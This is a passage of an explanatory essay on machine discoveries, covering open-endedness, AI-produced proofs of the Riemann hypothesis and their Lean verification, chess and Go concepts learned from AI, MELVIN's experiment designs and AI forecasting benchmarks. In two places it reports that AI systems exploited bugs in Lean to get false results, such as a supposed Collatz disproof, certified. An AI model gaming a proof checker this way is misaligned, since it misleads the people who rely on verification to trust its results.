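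The observer sees the artifacts one after another and tries to predict later ones. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong her prediction of artifact number T is when she has seen the first t of them. E stands for the average over any randomness in the artifacts. The system is novel if

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means that if she stopped learning at any point, there would always be a still less predictable artifact further in the future. The system is learnable if

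whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is learnable if seeing more of its artifacts always improves an observer's prediction of any later one. In a simple case, her loss when predicting design T after seeing t designs might equal T − t. After ten designs, her loss is 10 for the twentieth design and 20 for the thirtieth, so the system is novel because later designs are harder for her to predict. After she has seen fifteen, her loss for the twentieth falls to 5, so the system is also learnable.

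A television showing random static meets only one condition at a time. The observer first learns how often each brightness occurs, and after that nothing is new. If someone keeps switching it to a different, arbitrarily chosen kind of static, novelty returns, but she learns nothing about the next channel from the earlier ones.

Whether a system is open-ended, meaning that what it produces is both new and learnable, also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but couldn't learn the principles behind them. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand the designs but wouldn't find them new. Of the three observers they consider, only an engineering student would find the designs both new and learnable. The observer's memory matters too. Someone who reads ever more advanced Wikipedia articles eventually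 starts to forget the early ones, and if she forgets the definition of a derivative, she will struggle with the next article on calculus.

If a discovery has to be both new and learnable, then output that an observer can't learn from isn't a discovery for that observer, however brilliant it is. A mouse learns nothing about flight from a series of aircraft designs, but the same designs could be discoveries for a student or another AI system. Hughes and colleagues expect that the output of a superhuman system with a better memory than ours might remain open-ended to the system itself after people had stopped learning from it.

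Such output could still be very useful to people. A chess player who looks up every move in an endgame table will win without learning how. Similarly, a system might outperform whole fields of experts at producing effective drugs and still teach them no biology, because no biologist could learn the principles it used. Hughes and colleagues argue that any superintelligence must be open-ended, but it seems possible for a system to be superintelligent in its results and open-ended only for itself.

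The loss function also matters, because it expresses what the observer wants to learn. Suppose a system produces a long series of correct proofs. An observer who tries to predict only whether each new theorem is true will soon answer "yes" every time and no longer be surprised. If she tries to predict which methods the proofs use, she might learn something new from the same series for years, or it might look random to her. The value of unintelligible proofs therefore depends partly on what people want from a proof.

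### Whether an unintelligible proof is a proof

In December 2026 the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such proofs lack something essential. A proof, they say, gives people reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on anyone's word. Mathematicians often rely on one another's results, but in principle each of them can check a proof alone. That is possible only if the proof is intelligible and mathematicians can share its ideas. Someone who accepts a theorem because a program approved millions of lines of code is in much the same position as Tymoczko's Martians.

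De Toffoli and Duede also question the usual view that formal proofs are the ideal. On that view, ordinary proofs establish their conclusions, despite gaps and small mistakes, because people could in principle turn them into complete formal proofs. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of machine-made formal proofs may lead mathematicians to adopt a different ideal.

The argument about relying on someone's word is weaker than it looks, because a reader could check a proof herself and still not understand it. The formal proof about stacked spheres has half a million lines. At one line a minute, she could check them all in a little over four working years and might still have no idea why the theorem was true. De Toffoli and Duede have a better argument when they say that intelligible ideas sustain and extend mathematics, because a list of verified steps may not do that.

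DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further in *The Industrialization of Noise*, arguing that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". In their view, a formal check gives people only one bit of information, which is whether the proof passed. In 1979, they and the computer scientist Alan Perlis had argued that a theorem becomes accepted through a social process in which people read, criticize and reuse its proof.

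They also doubt that people can always trust that bit. In the summer of 2026, AI systems exploited bugs in Lean to get false results certified, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and an independent checker missed the errors too. A formal proof can also be correct but prove the wrong statement. Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces says that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. This is true of a cube but false for a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which the answer is 0, and mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula covers. These are good reasons to check the software and the definitions carefully. But they don't show that unreadable proofs aren't proofs, since people also make mistakes with readable ones, such as Kempe's flawed argument about maps, which stood for 11 years.

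*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) argues that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do what mathematicians need it to do. Weatherall and Wolfson use Kempe's argument to show that correctness isn't necessary, since his proof was wrong but his method of swapping colours remained central to later proofs. To show that correctness isn't sufficient, they discuss a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav, in which an oracle tells mathematicians whether any statement is true or false. Rav thought this would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent most of their methods and concepts while looking for proofs.

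The opposing view is that truth and understanding are both valuable, and that people can have one without the other. Peter Sarnak seems to assume this when he imagines, in a remark Gamburd quotes, knowing that important statements are "true (proven!) but not understanding why". Mathematicians have been in roughly that position with the four-colour theorem for decades. They accept that it is true, but many still hope for a simpler explanation.

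A new proof of the four colour theorem, posted in March 2026, shows that a proof can be harder to survey in one respect and still give new insight. According to Quanta Magazine, it needs a list of 8,202 arrangements, compared with 633 in a 1997 proof. But it revealed new structure in maps and gave a much faster way to colour them, in roughly n log n steps for n regions instead of n². For a million regions, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Carsten Thomassen, one of the mathematicians who found the new proof, says he will never stop thinking about a proof that needs no computer.

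People sometimes need to know only that a result is true, not why. A formal proof that a circuit never gives a wrong answer is useful to engineers even if nobody learns anything from reading it. But DeMillo and Lipton argue that in pure mathematics, knowing only that a conjecture is true adds little, because results that assume it remain valid as "if" statements either way. This understates the value of knowing whether a conjecture is true, which tells mathematicians whether to look for an explanation or a counterexample.

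The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), wants his colleagues to focus less on being first to prove a result and more on digesting it, until it has "its right proof rather than its first proof". This seems the most sensible way to treat an unintelligible proof. The proof can establish that a theorem is true, and people can then look for an explanation, perhaps with help from the system that found the proof.

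Explaining is also a cognitive task at which a superintelligent system should far exceed people. If a system kept proving theorems but couldn't explain any of them to mathematicians, it might be bad at explaining. Some theorems may have no explanation short enough for a person to use, and failing to provide one wouldn't count against the system. But if people later found simple explanations that it had missed, they would still be better than the system at an important part of mathematics.

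## What people have learned from machine discoveries

When a machine discovers something that nobody understands at first, the time people need to explain, reuse or extend it is one rough measure of how hard it is to understand. This measure works for a proof, a chess idea or a laboratory experiment.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Near a large number x, about one number in every ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is too high by only 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of x. For x equal to a trillion, the hypothesis limits the error to about 1.1 million.

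Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for s greater than 1. Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers. Each of its zeros with a real part β between 0 and 1 adds a wave to the error that grows roughly like x^β. These zeros lie symmetrically about the line with real part 1/2, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on it. OpenAI's result of October 2026, known as the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", still allows real parts up to 7/8. At x = 10^24, a zero with real part 7/8 could add a wave about 10^21 high, compared with 10^12 for a zero on the line, ignoring constant factors.

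Experts had unpacked the proof of that October result within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof relied partly on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered, and both worked on explaining it.

An earlier result followed a similar course. In August, Claude showed that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the line and are simple, meaning that the function's slope isn't also zero there. Anthropic says this was an unintended by-product of a request to settle the whole hypothesis. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check its findings, and two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined them. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri in September and a slight improvement by Knausgård, to more than 67.35%,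 in October.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

The proof of the full hypothesis is modeled on a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere but vanishes to a high order at every solution, meaning that the polynomial and many of its derivatives are zero there. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes to order 10 at every solution, there can be at most 1,000/10 = 100 solutions. For the same degree, a higher order lowers this limit.

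Whole numbers don't have derivatives in the ordinary sense, so it was unclear what could play the role of this order for the primes. Alpöge writes in his announcement, much of which Mowshowitz reprints, that he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and then guided the work to the right setting for the real problem. His timeline starts on 6 October with a determinant argument from OpenAI, so he was building on another machine discovery.

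This led the two of them to theta lifts, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Claude suggested chaining together about √x of these lifts for a sum over the primes up to x, or a million lifts for the primes up to a trillion. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea and admits that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. The timeline ends on 16 November, 41 days after it began.

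Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, sets out how the chain helps. The proof builds a large family of functions and calculates a determinant, which measures the volume they span. Let V be the logarithm of this volume divided by the number of dimensions. In simplified form, the proof shows that

A − 3L − 2I ≤ V ≤ A − mR + L

R measures how far a weighted sum over primes exceeds its expected value, and m is the length of the chain. A is a large term that appears on both sides, while L and I are error terms. The upper bound falls as R grows. The lower bound comes from arithmetic, roughly because a whole number other than zero can't be smaller than 1 in size. Comparing the two ends gives

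R ≤ (4L + 2I) / m

The chain's length divides the error terms much as Stepanov's order divides the degree. A zero to the right of the line would make the excess rise above this limit repeatedly, so there can't be one there or, by symmetry, to the left.

### How mathematicians checked 17 million lines

On 20 November Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, in 175,187 files, with no paper. Reading the code at one line a minute would take about 140 working years. Maier reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and found no comments. Alpöge had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages but later called this figure a joke. Landymore puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

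Nobody had to read the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to check it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement issued the next day by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof on four grounds.

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had already described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adapted the statement to suit this proof.
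2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it themselves and obtained the same raw proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not one that only looks like it. Two independent tools compared them and found them identical.
4. Every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean's own kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepted the proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

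The last reason matters because AI systems had exploited bugs in Lean a few months earlier to get false results certified. Two of the checkers used here come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that another checker, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Rubinstein ran his own checks on university servers for *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the final theorems depend on, and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

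These checks establish that the hypothesis is true but reveal nothing about why. They also establish a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

A human-written proof can be readable and still be wrong. In the same week, Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page manuscript that also claimed to prove the hypothesis. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

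### Whether the first version was merely bloated

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein reports that the compact edition passed every check, including those by six different kernels.

The compact edition is 224 times shorter than the original, but one edition of Sernau's proof is four times as long as the other, so the number of lines depends partly on coding style. Reading the compact edition at one line a minute would take about eight months, although a person would probably learn more from the longer edition.

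Most of the first version was clearly unnecessary. Sernau and his colleagues kept Alpöge's construction, proved identical statements, and needed only five days. Mathematicians took 21 years to cut the list of arrangements in the four-colour proof by a little more than half. Much of that proof's length seems to come from the problem, or at least from the only approach anyone has found. The 17 million lines mostly reflect how Alpöge and Claude produced them, since Alpöge was in a hurry and was not trying to be brief.

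However, the proof is still almost 700 pages long in Liu's version. Liu follows Sernau's version but writes in ordinary mathematical prose and relies only on published results, not on the Lean code. A specialist who needed an hour per page would spend about 88 working days on it, not counting the literature Liu cites.

The final step of the proof, which goes from the bound on primes to the absence of zeros, takes about seven pages, and nearly all the rest is spent proving the bound. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the main arithmetic estimate. So although the first version was merely bloated, no one has shown that Liu's is. Someone may find a concept that shortens the hard part to 70 pages, or that part may already be nearly as short as possible.

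### Tao's case for digesting proofs

Terence Tao argued that mathematicians should prepare for this situation in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in August 2026. He predicted a change from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". Mathematicians now earn publications, prizes and career advancement by being the first to prove a theorem, which makes sense when proofs are rare. If machines can produce proofs in bulk, more of the value lies in explaining, refereeing and publishing them. According to McBurnett, Tao called the last stage of digesting a theorem, when mathematicians find the right proof for it, "the most valuable part of the entire process".

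Even if Tao is right about where the effort is needed, people may not have to provide most of it. He describes AI's record at explaining mathematics as "decidedly mixed", because models tend to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. In the Riemann case, however, models have done much of the digesting.

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and a 265-page version the day after that, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen assumptions, none of which it proves outright. Jimmie Adriazola produced a 73-page account in the same way, identifying the steps it assumes without proof. Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into fourteen parts and links them to the code. By 1 December a person could also lecture on the proof, and Plus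 Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the lecture.

By early December experts could describe the strategy and say exactly where the difficulty lies. It is much less clear whether anyone could explain the hard estimate without referring to the text. In late November Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on formal proofs, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Written accounts since then have made his statement less accurate, but an explanation that a model wrote and one person edited is not necessarily one that mathematicians have absorbed.

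People have already extended the method. On 29 November, Liu and the company Axiom separately released proofs of the corresponding hypothesis for large families of number systems. Extending a proof used to be good evidence that somebody understood it, but it is weaker evidence now, because Axiom develops AI for mathematics and Liu thanks Codex and Claude for help with reasoning and drafting. De Toffoli and Duede's complaint that such proofs lack shared ideas may therefore still be partly right, though the ideas are reaching people faster than the first headlines suggested.

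### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero taught itself chess in 2017. People could easily follow its games, but the reasons for its moves were hidden in the weights of its network. They could still learn from patterns in its play. In *Game Changer* (2019), Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied its games and described, among other things, how readily it pushed a pawn at the edge of the board toward the enemy king. Strong players began to copy this.

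In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas that nobody had noticed in AlphaZero's games. For any position, AlphaZero's network produces a long list of internal numbers. The researchers defined a concept as a weighted sum of these numbers.

The researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that its search had rejected. They looked for a weighted sum of the numbers that was higher for the preferred lines and used as few of the numbers as possible. Suppose there were only two numbers, and the preferred lines gave (3, 1) and (2, 5) while their rejected alternatives gave (1, 4) and (0, 2). The first number alone would separate each pair, since 3 is more than 1 and 2 is more than 0, but the second would fail on the first pair, since 1 is less than 4.

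Many such directions are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways.

- For teachability, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and trained it on positions that illustrate the concept. They kept the concept only if this student then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind, and did so better than after training on random positions.
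- For novelty, they compared the network's internal numbers for AlphaZero's own games with those for games between people. They kept a concept if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the concepts that remained. Each first solved puzzles alone, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to a second set, and finally solved a third set that used the same concepts. Each round had four puzzles per concept, and each player worked on three or four concepts. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words.

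All four did better in the last round than in the first, by about 6 to 42 percentage points. Each round had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain amounts to one more puzzle solved.

Luck could explain much of any one player's improvement. If someone has a 40% chance of solving each puzzle, their scores on two rounds of 12 will typically differ by about 20 percentage points. Luck is less likely to explain why all four players improved. If each was equally likely to get better or worse, all four would improve about one time in sixteen. The study also had no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from easier puzzles at the end.

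The study suggests that some of the world's best chess players can learn a machine's unfamiliar ideas from about a dozen examples. The lesson was short, but the first version of the study came nearly six years after AlphaZero's first chess games.

### How human Go changed after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go is much larger, though it doesn't identify individual concepts. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the best move. If the best move gives a player a 52% chance of winning and the move she chooses gives her 49%, she has lost three percentage points.

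The quality of professional Go play changed little for decades, then improved sharply after AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in 2016. By one measure, the share of games with a novel strategy also rose, from 63% in 2015 to 88% in 2018, and the novel moves were better on average than earlier ones.

Go teachers used to tell students not to invade a corner too early, because the opponent gains a strong wall facing the rest of the board. In online games around the start of 2017, a later version of AlphaGo invaded corners in the opening and kept winning. Professionals now do this routinely, and they often explain it in familiar terms, by saying that the wall is worth less than they had thought.

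AlphaGo's games alone don't seem to have been enough to improve how professionals played. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Shin and two colleagues found that professionals' decisions improved once open-source programs became available, rather than right after people saw AlphaGo play. The first important one, Leela Zero, appeared in late 2017. AlphaGo's published games showed only the moves it had played, but with Leela Zero a player could enter any position, try a different move and see how the estimated chance of winning changed.

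Players may also have copied moves without understanding them. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found that the improvement was greatest in the opening, where a player can memorize a program's recommendations, and greater for younger players. A program that judges human moves will rate them higher when they imitate a program's moves, though such programs are so much stronger than people that the imitated moves are very likely better too.

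Memorization can't explain all of the change, because players couldn't have memorized moves for novel positions. Still, the Go results are clearer evidence of better decisions than of better understanding. In a stricter test, players would explain a recommended move and then predict what the program would do after a small change to the position.

### Experiments that MELVIN designed

In physics, people have turned a machine's design into a general principle. Two particles are entangled if their measurement results are linked in a way that no separate description of each particle can explain. Mario Krenn and colleagues at the University of Vienna wanted to entangle several photons in more complicated ways than usual, but couldn't find a suitable arrangement of equipment by hand, so Krenn wrote a program called MELVIN to search for one. They described it in *Automated Search for New Quantum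 Experiments* (2016).

MELVIN starts with a toolbox of standard parts, such as mirrors, beam splitters and crystals that convert laser light into pairs of photons. It combines them at random, calculates the quantum state that would result, and compares it with the target. When an arrangement works, the program removes unnecessary parts, and it can add a useful arrangement to the toolbox as a new part.

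Even so, one of the solutions puzzled Krenn. He and his colleagues traced the method it used to an experiment that Xingyu Zou, Lijun Wang and Leonard Mandel had published in 1991. Two crystals can each produce a pair of photons, and the equipment lines up the photons' paths so that nobody can tell which crystal a photon came from. The two possibilities then combine into one quantum state. Within about a year of describing MELVIN, Krenn and his colleagues had worked out that they could use this to create many kinds of entanglement. They named the principle "entanglement by path identity" in a 2017 paper.

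Krenn, Xuemei Gu and Anton Zeilinger soon found a simple way to draw such experiments. *Quantum Experiments and Graphs* (2017) represents each detector by a dot and each crystal by a line between the two detectors that receive its photons. For example, four detectors a, b, c and d might have crystals on the lines ab, cd, ac and bd. If two crystals each emit a pair of photons and every detector receives exactly one photon, the pairs came either from ab and cd or from ac and bd. The resulting state combines these two possibilities.

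A perfect matching is a set of lines that touches every dot exactly once. Mathematicians had studied perfect matchings for more than a century, so the physicists could apply old theorems to new experiments. For example, they might want all the photons to have the same value, which could be any one of several. With four photons, there can be three possible values, because four dots have three perfect matchings that don't share a line. With six or more photons, a theorem limits the simplest version of the method to two values, so nobody had to build the larger experiments to discover this limit.

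This is the strongest evidence of understanding in any of the four fields. People found a principle behind one strange design, used that principle to create others, and learned what the method can't do.

Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari (2025) used another program to design gravitational-wave detectors, and published fifty of its best results in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*. People have still not explained most of these designs. Adhikari, a physicist at Caltech, has said that it took months to understand one, which sends light around an extra three-kilometre ring before measuring it. The trick came from theoretical work by Russian physicists decades earlier. He estimates that it could have made the LIGO detectors 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start.

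### How much human time each discovery took

The time from a discovery to its explanation or reuse is easier to find than the number of hours people worked.

| Discovery | Time to explain | Time to reuse or extend | Why people didn't understand it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | under 2 weeks | unclear | unfamiliar links between known ideas |
| Riemann hypothesis | days for the strategy, about 10 for a full written account | 9 days | too long to survey, mostly from bloat |
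| AlphaZero's chess ideas | 1 to 2 years from its games, 6 from its network | one course of puzzles per player | opaque method and some unlearned concepts |
| AlphaGo's style of play | 1 to 2 years, partly | 1 to 2 years | opaque method |
| MELVIN's design | about 1 year | under 2 years | a principle that people had overlooked |
| Gravitational-wave detector | months, for one design | none so far | a forgotten idea |

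The Riemann proof was not necessarily easier to understand than a chess move. The mathematicians of 2026 had AI models to rewrite, summarize and check the proof, while people who studied AlphaZero in 2018 had little besides its games. Far more people also worked on the Riemann proof at once. Fifty of them working eight hours a day for ten days would put in 4,000 hours, or about two years of work for one person.

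The two cases also differ in which step takes more work. Extracting a concept from AlphaZero was hard, but learning it took a few examples. With the Riemann hypothesis, models can extract an outline in a day, but a person still needs months to learn the full proof. A hundred specialists would spend about 70,000 hours in total on Liu's 700 pages, so a much shorter proof would save a great deal of time even if it took years to find.

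None of these discoveries suggests cognitive closure, because people made progress on each one as soon as they had better tools, a shorter text or the right older idea. Most of the new concepts were also closely related to ones that specialists already had. MELVIN's trick had already been published in 1991, and the Riemann proof derives from a 1969 method.

But these cases are a biased sample, because a discovery becomes a well-known example only after people have learned something from it. The chess study, for example, discarded every concept that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples. The discarded concepts may be meaningless, or they may be the ones that are hardest to teach. Researchers could show some of them to grandmasters too, and show physicists the detector designs that nobody has explained. If people kept failing to learn what another AI system learned easily, that would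 be the first real evidence of closure from a machine discovery.

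## Prediction and other abilities called oracular

The machine discoveries that people have learned from came from tasks that people also attempt. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system might have skills that humans lack altogether, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals, communicating with animals, and "oracular abilities", meaning the ability to make very good predictions from large amounts of data. They count such skills as superhuman by definition, because a machine that can do a task no human can do outperforms all humans at it.

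When every human scores zero on a task, a machine can easily earn the label. A radio outperforms every human at picking up radio waves, and a thought decoder that got one word in a hundred right would outperform everyone too. A phone app that turns barking into English sentences might seem to qualify if nobody could show that the sentences were wrong. Because a percentile can't show whether a machine does such a task well, each of these skills needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on how people perform.

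Good measures of prediction already exist. People also forecast elections, wars and prices, so an oracular ability has to mean predicting things better than any human could. A system can have this ability whether or not it is an oracle, meaning a system that only answers questions.

### How to score a forecast

The most common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

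If the event's true chance is q, the score a forecaster can expect is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second part is zero when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting their honest estimate. *AI World Cup 2026* (2026) explains that this is why researchers prefer such rules, which are called proper scoring rules. The plain distance between p and y is not a proper scoring rule. For an event with a 70% chance, an honest forecast has an expected distance of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an expected distance of only 0.30.

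The first part, q(1 − q), is luck that no forecaster can remove. With a true chance of 70%, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The perfect forecaster's lead averages only 0.04 per question, with a gain of 0.16 if the event happens and a loss of 0.24 if it doesn't. The expected lead reaches twice its standard error after about 84 independent questions like this. Against a rival who says 65%, the lead shrinks to 0.0025 and the number of questions rises to about 1,340.

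A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration alone shows little skill. Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance every day is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Someone who forecasts 90% on 50 days, 45 of them wet, and 10% on the other 50, five of them wet, is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09.

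Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, are also usually well calibrated and informative. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that even a good forecaster can beat a busy market by only about 0.01 to 0.03 Brier points. If the results vary as much as in the 70% example, confirming a lead of 0.02 points would take more than 300 questions.

### AI forecasters against the best people

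The research that Morris and colleagues cite for oracular prediction found that GPT-4 forecast poorly. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023), Philipp Schoenegger and Peter Park entered GPT-4 in a three-month tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Its average Brier score (lower is better) on 23 questions was 0.20, against 0.07 for the human crowd, and it did not do significantly better than answering 50% every time.

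Metaculus runs regular contests between AI systems, which it calls bots, and its professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots forecast 297 questions on subjects from elections to car deliveries. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then combined the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on the other questions and compared them with the professionals' combined forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened.

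| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The last column shows what each score would mean if every question had a yes-or-no answer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the summer result. The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In spring, the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though some types had few questions.

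ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the other main comparison. Half of its questions are "market" questions from prediction platforms, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. The other half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from data series such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The institute's earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, put GPT-4.5 at a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters at 0.081, and projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

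Parity with superforecasters came slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* no longer found a statistically significant difference between several systems and superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to review their reasoning. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked higher than the superforecasters.

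These superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better when they work in teams and revise. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is fair. The Metaculus contests avoid the problem by using fresh human forecasts, and they also show near-parity.

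Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans at traditional questions. The claim that they equal top humans is well supported, but the evidence that they beat them comes mostly from open tournaments such as the Metaculus Cup, where bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports those standings but compares them to exhibition results. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, which makes it eighty times faster, assuming a 40-hour week. That speed is impressive, but it isn't yet the ability to predict what the best human forecasters can't.

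### Leaked answers and copied prices

To get results quickly, researchers often test a model on past events and ask it to forecast as if it were still an earlier date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show how such tests can give away the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 gives a model a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The model can infer that the answer is no, because the researcher needs a question whose answer is already known, and she wouldn't have turned 100 until 2026. Search engines can also reveal later events, even when results are restricted by date. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

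A faint memory of the answer is enough to distort a test. If an honest forecast is 60% and the event happened, the score is 0.16. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, improves the score to 0.04, which gives the model three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive this rule and also show that the usual check for leaks, which compares a model's scores on events before and after its training ended, doesn't work. Four of five leading models failed the check on questions they couldn't have memorized, because a model's legitimate knowledge also goes stale with time. They recommend looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the training cut-off, or comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers.

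The review *AI forecasting in 2026* concluded that no earlier claim of parity with superforecasters had ruled out leaks and luck. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet, but researchers then have to wait for the outcomes.

A model can copy its answers even when the questions are about the future. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unchanged. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index of (1 − √Brier) × 100, so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Copying the price scored 70.9, and three quarters of the leaderboard scored no higher. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices,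 scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and only 51.5 without it.

Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt. After correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. A test of independent skill should hide the price or score only the improvement over it.

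Some scoring schemes also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine many questions that all depend on one evenly balanced election. A forecaster who says 50% to everything is certain to score 0.25, where lower is better. One who bets everything on a single party scores either 0 or 1, which is worse on average but gives a much better chance of coming first. If ten companies gamble on different outcomes, the winner may look like an oracle. Repeating the contest on unrelated questions would expose most of the gamblers.

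### Questions that AI systems still forecast badly

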